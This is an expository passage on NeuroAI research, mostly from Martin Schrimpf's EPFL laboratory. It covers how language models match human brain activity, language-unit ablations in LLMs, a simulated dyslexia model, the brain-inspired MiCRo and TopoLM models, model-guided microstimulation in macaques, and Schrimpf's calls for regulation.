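This only partly answers the objection about the quantity of training text. The 100-million-word model went through its text many times, processing almost 1.9 billion tokens in all, and children learn from speech in a world they can see and touch. The experiment was a better test of the 2021 correlation because these models differed only in their training, whereas the original 43 differed in dozens of ways. Models that predicted words better again matched the brain better, until further gains in prediction brought no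 improvement in the match. The experiment cannot show whether the match comes from prediction itself or from generally useful features, since a model acquires both as it trains.

Hosseini and colleagues also corrected the 2021 account of untrained models. The software library that supplied GPT-2 uses a particular recipe to set the random starting weights. When the team instead drew all the weights from a single bell curve, the untrained model's score on the fMRI data fell to around zero, so the architecture alone does not produce the match. They added that a trained model's score means little unless it exceeds what a good set of starting weights can achieve. Reading times are an even weaker test of how a model represents language, because both kinds of untrained model predicted them well above chance.

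Schrimpf continued to work on untrained models at EPFL. In 2024 he, Badr AlKhamissi, Tuckute and Antoine Bosselut presented SUMA, a shallow transformer-like network with random weights, in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*. They examined the transformer's components and found that two mattered most for the match to brain activity: the way it splits text into tokens, and attention, which mixes information from different words. A simple form of recurrence improved the match further. They proposed that the brain's language network might work like an untrained encoder whose output a trained system then uses. That is a bold reading of the scores, because an untrained model's result can depend heavily on its starting weights.

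### Stricter controls

An untrained network can score well partly because brain recordings contain regularities that have little to do with understanding language. For example, neighbouring moments resemble each other, and common words differ from rare ones. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four requirements for models. A model must predict brain activity better than strict controls do, and it must reproduce how different recording sites relate to one another. Removing a particular kind of linguistic information from the model must worsen only the predictions expected to depend on it. Finally, the model's score must approach how well one brain recording predicts another. The controls included the model's own activity shifted in time, which should do much worse if the match depends on the words a person is hearing at that moment.

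Jia assessed 146 combinations of model and data, and none passed any of the tests. The method can give a positive result. It did so when Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and repeated recordings in one of the datasets passed the test of relations between sites.

This is limited evidence against the 2021 study. Jia used six small language models, but not GPT2-xl or the 2021 recordings, and 134 of the 146 results came from a single dataset. Only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero before any comparison with controls, so there was little successful prediction for the controls to account for. Jia also acknowledges that such strict controls can absorb some real language-related signal.

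The general worry applies to the 2021 study. The team held out individual sentences, not whole passages, so the data used for fitting often included neighbouring sentences on the same subject, which people had read within seconds of the test sentence. This could have made the scores too high.

### Choosing sentences to drive the brain

Tuckute led an experiment that avoids this problem by using unconnected sentences and testing its predictions on new people. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues aimed to change brain activity as well as predict it. Schrimpf was a co-author and Fedorenko the senior author. They released a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in January 2024.

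Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. For each sentence, the team averaged the response across the left-hemisphere language network, then fitted a linear map from one layer of GPT2-xl to that average. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.38, with a ceiling of 0.56. The team then used the fitted model to search about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

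The "drive" sentences were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." The "suppress" sentences were like "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read all 500 of these sentences, mixed in with the original 1,000. The drive sentences produced a response 85.7% higher than the original sentences did, and the suppress sentences produced one 97.5% lower.

Four more people read the sentences grouped by type. The effects went in the same directions but were smaller, with responses 12.9% higher for the driving sentences and 56.6% lower for the suppressing ones. The size of the driving effect therefore depends heavily on the set-up, while the suppression changed less. In a third version, the team had the model alter random sentences word by word. In two people, the sentences altered to raise the response raised it by 57%, but those altered to lower it did not, probably because many of the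 altered sentences read like word lists.

The predictions also worked for individual sentences. Across all 1,500 sentences in the first test, they correlated with the new participants' responses at 0.43, and the team estimated that a perfect model would reach 0.62. For the ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 and the estimated maximum was 0.39.

This is much stronger evidence than a high score on existing recordings. The team predicted responses to sentences nobody had yet read in the scanner, many of them far outside the range of the first 1,000, and the responses of new participants moved in the predicted direction. A quirk of one dataset could not easily produce that. The result shows that GPT2-xl contains information about what makes the language network respond more strongly, and that this is similar enough across people to help predict responses in new participants.

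The study by Tuckute and colleagues does not show that the model and the brain process sentences in the same way, because its target was one number per sentence, which is much easier to control than a detailed pattern of activity. They also found that BERT, a model that reads in both directions, could replace GPT2-xl and still predict held-out responses well. Surprise was a large part of what the effective sentences had in common. The lower the probability GPT2-xl assigned to a sentence, the stronger the response (a correlation of 0.30 among the ordinary sentences), and sentences that people judged ungrammatical or implausible also produced stronger responses. A brain that predicts words would respond this way, but so would one that has to work harder to make sense of sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will."

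### Models that outgrow the language network

GPT2-xl is now a very old and very small language model. Researchers disagree about whether its successors match the brain better. Hosseini and colleagues cited earlier work in which model size was the main influence on how well models predict fMRI responses, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* also reported a better match in larger models.

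Schrimpf's laboratory reached a different conclusion in *From Language to Cognition*, a 2025 paper by AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and others. They followed models of eight sizes through training on 300 billion tokens. When they controlled for the larger number of features that bigger models give the linear map, size no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain. The link between next-word prediction and brain match, the main finding of the 2021 study, weakened once models became better at language than people.

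Their explanation draws on a distinction that Fedorenko, Tenenbaum and others had made in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence is using it to reason and to apply knowledge of the world. In the 2025 experiments, the models' match to the brain rose with formal competence and was much less closely related to functional competence, which kept improving afterwards. This fits what neuroscientists know of the brain's language network, which processes language but does little of the brain's reasoning. Much of what has made recent models so capable may therefore have no counterpart in the regions that Schrimpf was trying to model. Much about those regions also remains unexplained, since no model came close to the ceiling on the laboratory's stricter 2025 benchmarks, as GPT2-xl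 had seemed to do on earlier ones.

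## The EPFL laboratory: models that predict and change brain activity

Schrimpf's NeuroAI laboratory at EPFL belongs to the Neuro-X institute and to the schools of Life Sciences and of Computer and Communication Sciences. He told EPFL that he chose the university because it is strong in machine learning, neuroscience and neurotechnology, and puts research to practical use. He hopes to build an accurate computer model of human intelligence and the brain mechanisms behind it, mainly in perception and language. He also wants the model to have practical uses, such as restoring some sight to people with visual impairments.

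In 2025 he received an Early Career Fellowship from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, to model how the brain turns what a person sees into meaning. According to Schmidt Sciences, the project combines large-scale brain recordings with AI to study how sensory information feeds into language and thought, and what goes wrong in disorders such as dyslexia.

To simulate a disorder or an electrode, a model needs parts that correspond to parts of the brain. An ordinary language model has no obvious parts of this kind, so the laboratory used a test from neuroscience to look for them.

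### Language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the localizer for the human language network to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, and recorded the activity of every unit at the output of every layer. They then used a statistical test to measure how reliably each unit responded more to the sentences, and defined the units with the highest values as the model's language network. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 3 has 131,072 such units, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

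To test whether the units that responded to sentences mattered, the team set their output to zero in ten of the models. In one demonstration, five models normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog." After losing the top 1% of its language units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", and the other four produced similar gibberish. When the models instead lost a random 1% of their units, four still finished the sentence correctly and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb."

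The team also measured the damage with three sets of language tests. These are the average scores for five of the ten models:

| Model | Intact | 1% language units removed | 1% random units removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |

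In one of the tests, BLiMP, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing gives 50%. Six of the ten models' scores fell to between 49% and 56%. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered Gemma-2B's scores by 24 points on average, but LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than two.

The selected units also behaved somewhat like the human language network. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and little to arithmetic or computer code. They predicted brain recordings better than random units, but only when the team used a very small share of the model's units. For the recordings of people reading short passages, AlKhamissi and colleagues kept each passage entirely in the fitting data or entirely in the test data, which avoids a weakness of the 2021 study.

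This is good evidence that the units matter to the models, but weaker evidence that they matter especially for language, because units that respond strongly to sentences may simply be the most active ones, and a random sample does not control for that. People with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic and reason, but a language model receives every problem as text, so AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units cannot do any task posed in words. Schrimpf was more hopeful in EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), saying that the damaged models could probably still do everything else well, although the team had not tested this.

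The same method worked less well for other abilities. The team compared hard and easy sums to find units for demanding thought, and stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs to find units for social reasoning. Removing the units had the expected effect in three of ten models for mathematics and in four for social reasoning. Several models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the mathematics questions even before any units were removed, so their scores could not fall much further. The social test also used only ten stories of each kind. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to 16 models with up to 90 billion weights and added a comparison with the least active units.

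### A model of dyslexia

Dyslexia makes reading difficult for people of normal intelligence. Many people with dyslexia have reduced activity in the visual word form area, a region on the left side of the brain that responds to written words, but researchers disagree about whether this causes dyslexia or results from it. They cannot ethically switch off the region in a healthy person to find out.

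In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) simulated dyslexia in Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and ranked its units by how much more they responded to the words than to the other pictures. They then switched off more and more of the top-ranked units until the model's score fell to 65% on a test that clinicians use to screen for dyslexia, in which the reader judges whether strings of letters are real words. That threshold is one standard deviation below the human average. Reaching it required switching off 6.89% of the units in the layers they chose.

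They then tested the damaged model on new words, on visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and on matching sentences to pictures. The changes are relative to the intact model:

| Test | Word units removed | Same number of random units removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising real words | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | No significant change | −21% |
| Matching sentences to pictures | +10% | −13% |

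The team kept removing units until the model scored poorly on reading, so that score was guaranteed. The informative result is that the other two abilities survived, which they did not when the team removed random units. However, the puzzle test had only twelve easy items. Two other models showed the same pattern.

The damaged model also read better in Comic Sans and in OpenDyslexic, a font designed for dyslexic readers, than in Arial, and it read worse in Papyrus than in Arial. The intact model showed no significant differences between fonts. Honarmand and colleagues now use the model to design a new font. In June 2025, Schrimpf had told Quanta Magazine that such a font was one of the laboratory's dreams.

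The damaged model matched dyslexic readers only in part. Its accuracy fell by 8% on made-up words that sound like real ones, such as "beaf", and dyslexic readers did 9% worse than other readers on these items. But dyslexic readers also did 6% worse on items with swapped letters, such as "golve", where the model showed no significant change. Honarmand and colleagues take their result as support for the common view that dyslexia is mainly a problem with the sounds of words. The human data came from a study by Luke and colleagues (2023) whose title states the opposite: *Dyslexics exhibit an orthographic, not a phonological deficit in lexical decision*.

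The simulated damage also differs from dyslexia, in which the word area is less active. Turning the model's word units down had little effect, and only switching them off completely produced the selective reading problem. That is closer to a person losing the ability to read after a brain injury. The units were also in the part of the model that processes language. When the team removed word units from the part that processes images, puzzle scores fell more than reading scores.

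Schrimpf told EPFL (2026) that he knew of no other NeuroAI work that had modelled patients instead of healthy people. He said the laboratory was now studying depression and the visual hallucinations linked to Parkinson's disease. He expects some clinicians to remain unconvinced for a while, but thinks they will eventually have to accept the evidence.

### Building the specialists in

Ordinary models have no reliable equivalent of the brain's networks for reasoning and social thought, so the laboratory also built a model that has them by design. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer of a trained language model. They call the copies experts and named them after the functions of four brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each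 token to one expert. In EPFL's example, Emma is splitting a 60-franc bill among three friends, one of whom has lost his job and is too proud to say so. The router sends tokens about the sum to the logic expert and tokens about the friend's pride to the social expert.

The team trained the model, called MiCRo, in three stages:

1. They collected 3,055 problems with step-by-step answers written by OpenAI's o1 model. GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the answers with one of the four experts, and each expert trained on its own sentences.
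2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same problems.
3. They trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples with no labels.

The specialisation lasted through the third stage, although that stage had 300 times as many examples as the first. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. The router's choices also fitted people's judgements of the 1,000 sentences from Tuckute's scanner experiment. The more people judged a sentence to be about someone's thoughts, the more likely the router was to choose the social expert (a correlation of 0.7).

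An expert trained on logic can be expected to do logic, so the localizers were a more independent test. Their results were mixed. The localizer for demanding thought picked out the logic expert. The language localizer picked out the language expert in the early layers but the world-knowledge expert in the later ones. The social localizer worked poorly, though better in the larger model.

MiCRo did at least as well on reasoning tests as a model with the same four copies and training data but no assigned roles. The gain was clear for a model with 1 billion weights but inconsistent for one with 3 billion, the largest the team tried. Leading models are far larger, so it is unknown whether the design would help them. No one has compared the logic, social and world-knowledge experts with activity in the matching brain networks, because few suitable recordings exist. For now, the practical benefit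 is that a user can change how the model approaches a question by switching off an expert, without rewriting the prompt.

### Giving the units a place

In the cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things, which keeps the wiring between them short. The units in a standard network have no position, so researchers cannot use it to simulate an electrode that affects everything within a millimetre. Topographic models solve this by placing the units on a simulated sheet of cortex. Such models already existed for vision, and *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applied the same principle to language.

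TopoLM is a small transformer modelled on GPT-2. Each of its layers has 784 units, which the team placed at random on a grid of 28 by 28. During training the model learns to predict the next word, as usual, but a second term in the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) penalises it when neighbouring units respond differently. For layer $k$ the penalty is

$$SL_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{corr}(\mathbf{r}_k, \mathbf{d}_k)\right).$$

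The list $\mathbf{r}_k$ holds, for every pair of units, the correlation between their activities. The list $\mathbf{d}_k$ holds one divided by the distance between them, so close pairs have high values. If the closest pairs are also the most alike, the two lists rise and fall together and the penalty approaches 0. If distance makes no difference, it is 0.5. The total loss is

$$\ell = TL + \sum_k \alpha_k\, SL_k,$$

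where $TL$ is the error in predicting words and $\alpha_k$, which the team set to 2.5, controls how much the layout counts. To save computation, they calculated the penalty on five small patches of each layer at a time.

The penalty makes clusters of some kind almost certain, but it does not determine which words they respond to. TopoLM's training used no brain data, yet the model developed separate clusters for verbs and nouns, as the human cortex does. Rathi and colleagues measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random pattern and 1 for a perfectly smooth one. The brain scans scored 0.96, TopoLM 0.48 and the same model without the penalty 0.11. When the team blurred the models' activity to imitate fMRI, TopoLM's score rose to 0.81 and that of the model without the penalty to 0.60, so blurring alone creates much of the apparent clustering.

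A better test used an earlier brain study that had found separate responses to verbs and nouns for concrete words but not for abstract ones. TopoLM showed the same difference, with clustering of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the ordinary model scored about 0.1 for both. Neither model reproduced the human language network's stronger response to sentences than to unconnected words.

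The layout had little effect on performance. TopoLM scored 0.71 on BLiMP, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model, and 0.78 on Brain-Score, compared with 0.80, but it did slightly better on GLUE. TopoLM's main limitation is that each layer has a separate sheet, so a simulated current cannot spread from one layer to the next as it could through real tissue.

### Steering what monkeys see

In the sentence experiment, researchers had changed brain activity by choosing what people read. With a topographic model, the laboratory could also try to choose where to stimulate the brain directly.

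Existing visual implants stimulate the early visual areas, where neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so an array of electrodes can draw simple shapes and even letters in spots of light. Faces and objects are represented further along, in IT, where the layout is far harder to interpret and nobody knows in advance what a given electrode will do. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used a model to try to predict these effects. The EPFL team worked entirely on computers, and researchers at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in Amsterdam tested the predictions on two sighted macaques that already had implants in IT for other experiments.

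Mehrer and colleagues first matched the model to each animal. They recorded from the electrodes while the monkeys looked at 4,000 computer-generated images, then showed the same images to topographic vision models. They moved a simulated array of 64 electrodes across the model's sheet until the simulated responses best matched the recorded ones, which gave each real electrode a counterpart in the model.

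Next they simulated the current. At a distance $d$ from the electrode, it changes a unit's activity by

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f_{\text{pulse}},\, r_{\text{max}})\cdot e^{-d/\lambda(I)}.$$

The first part grows with the pulse rate $f_{\text{pulse}}$, up to a limit of 200 spikes per second. The second part makes the effect fade with distance, more slowly when the current $I$ is stronger. For each electrode, the team also generated series of seven images that changed gradually from one that the site responded to weakly to one that it responded to strongly. The model predicted which combinations of electrode and images would shift a monkey's choices most.

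In the real task, a monkey saw one image from the series and chose which end of the series it resembled more. On some trials, the researchers switched on the current. The two experiments gave different results:

| | Did the model predict which combinations worked best? | Did stimulation shift choices in the intended direction overall? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, both monkeys | Yes (correlations of 0.58 and 0.53) | No significant shift |
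| Experiment 2, one monkey, more electrode sites to choose from | No (correlation of 0.09) | Yes (effect size 0.67, p = 0.043) |

An effect size of 0.67 means that the average shift was two-thirds of the standard deviation between combinations. That is fairly large, but the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The second monkey missed the second experiment because the signal from its implant had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment showed both that the model could predict the effects and that the stimulation worked overall. They also had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and images. That comparison matters because the team made the image series from the monkeys' own recordings, so a current might have shifted choices without the topographic model's help. The results are promising, but they do not yet show that a model is needed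 to choose the stimulation.

The team also used the model to visualize what a person might see during stimulation. When they simulated a strong current in a region that responds to faces, the reconstructed image of a cat gained a second face where its tail had been. When doctors in an earlier study stimulated a face region in an epilepsy patient, he similarly reported seeing faces on top of whatever he was looking at.

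In both monkey experiments, the current could only bias how the animal saw an image it was already looking at. Nobody has yet used the method to make an animal see an object that is not there, which is what a blind person would need. In EPFL's *AI brings object-level vision prosthetics closer to reality* (2026), Schrimpf calls this the bigger goal. Cochlear implants do not fully restore hearing, so the laboratory will next try similar models for it with a grant from the Horton Health Foundation.

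### Machine intelligence and the law

Schrimpf thinks that human intelligence can be reduced to computation. He told Quanta Magazine in June 2025 that current AI systems "look pretty darn intelligent", despite their flaws. He called intelligence "a pattern of information processing that can arise elsewhere" than in biology, and argued that if human behaviour comes from physical processes, nothing in principle prevents people from building such processes artificially. This does not unsettle him, because he thinks human experience is unique because of what a person lives through, and that the building blocks have little to do with it. He hopes that a digital twin, a model close enough to stand in for the brain, is only a few decades away.

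He is more concerned about how people might use such models. He said researchers are still far from influencing decisions or general memory, but an accurate model of cognition should make it possible to induce specific perceptions. He considers legislation critical, but says that policymakers do not realise what is already possible and that much of what people can do to the brain today has no legal framework. His laboratory is consulting experts as its work moves towards possible products.

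Schrimpf also worries that "the timelines are going too fast" with technology that influences the brain. He gave AI as an example of a technology that the public noticed late and that people had to make safe afterwards. He said security seems to be an afterthought in whatever society develops.
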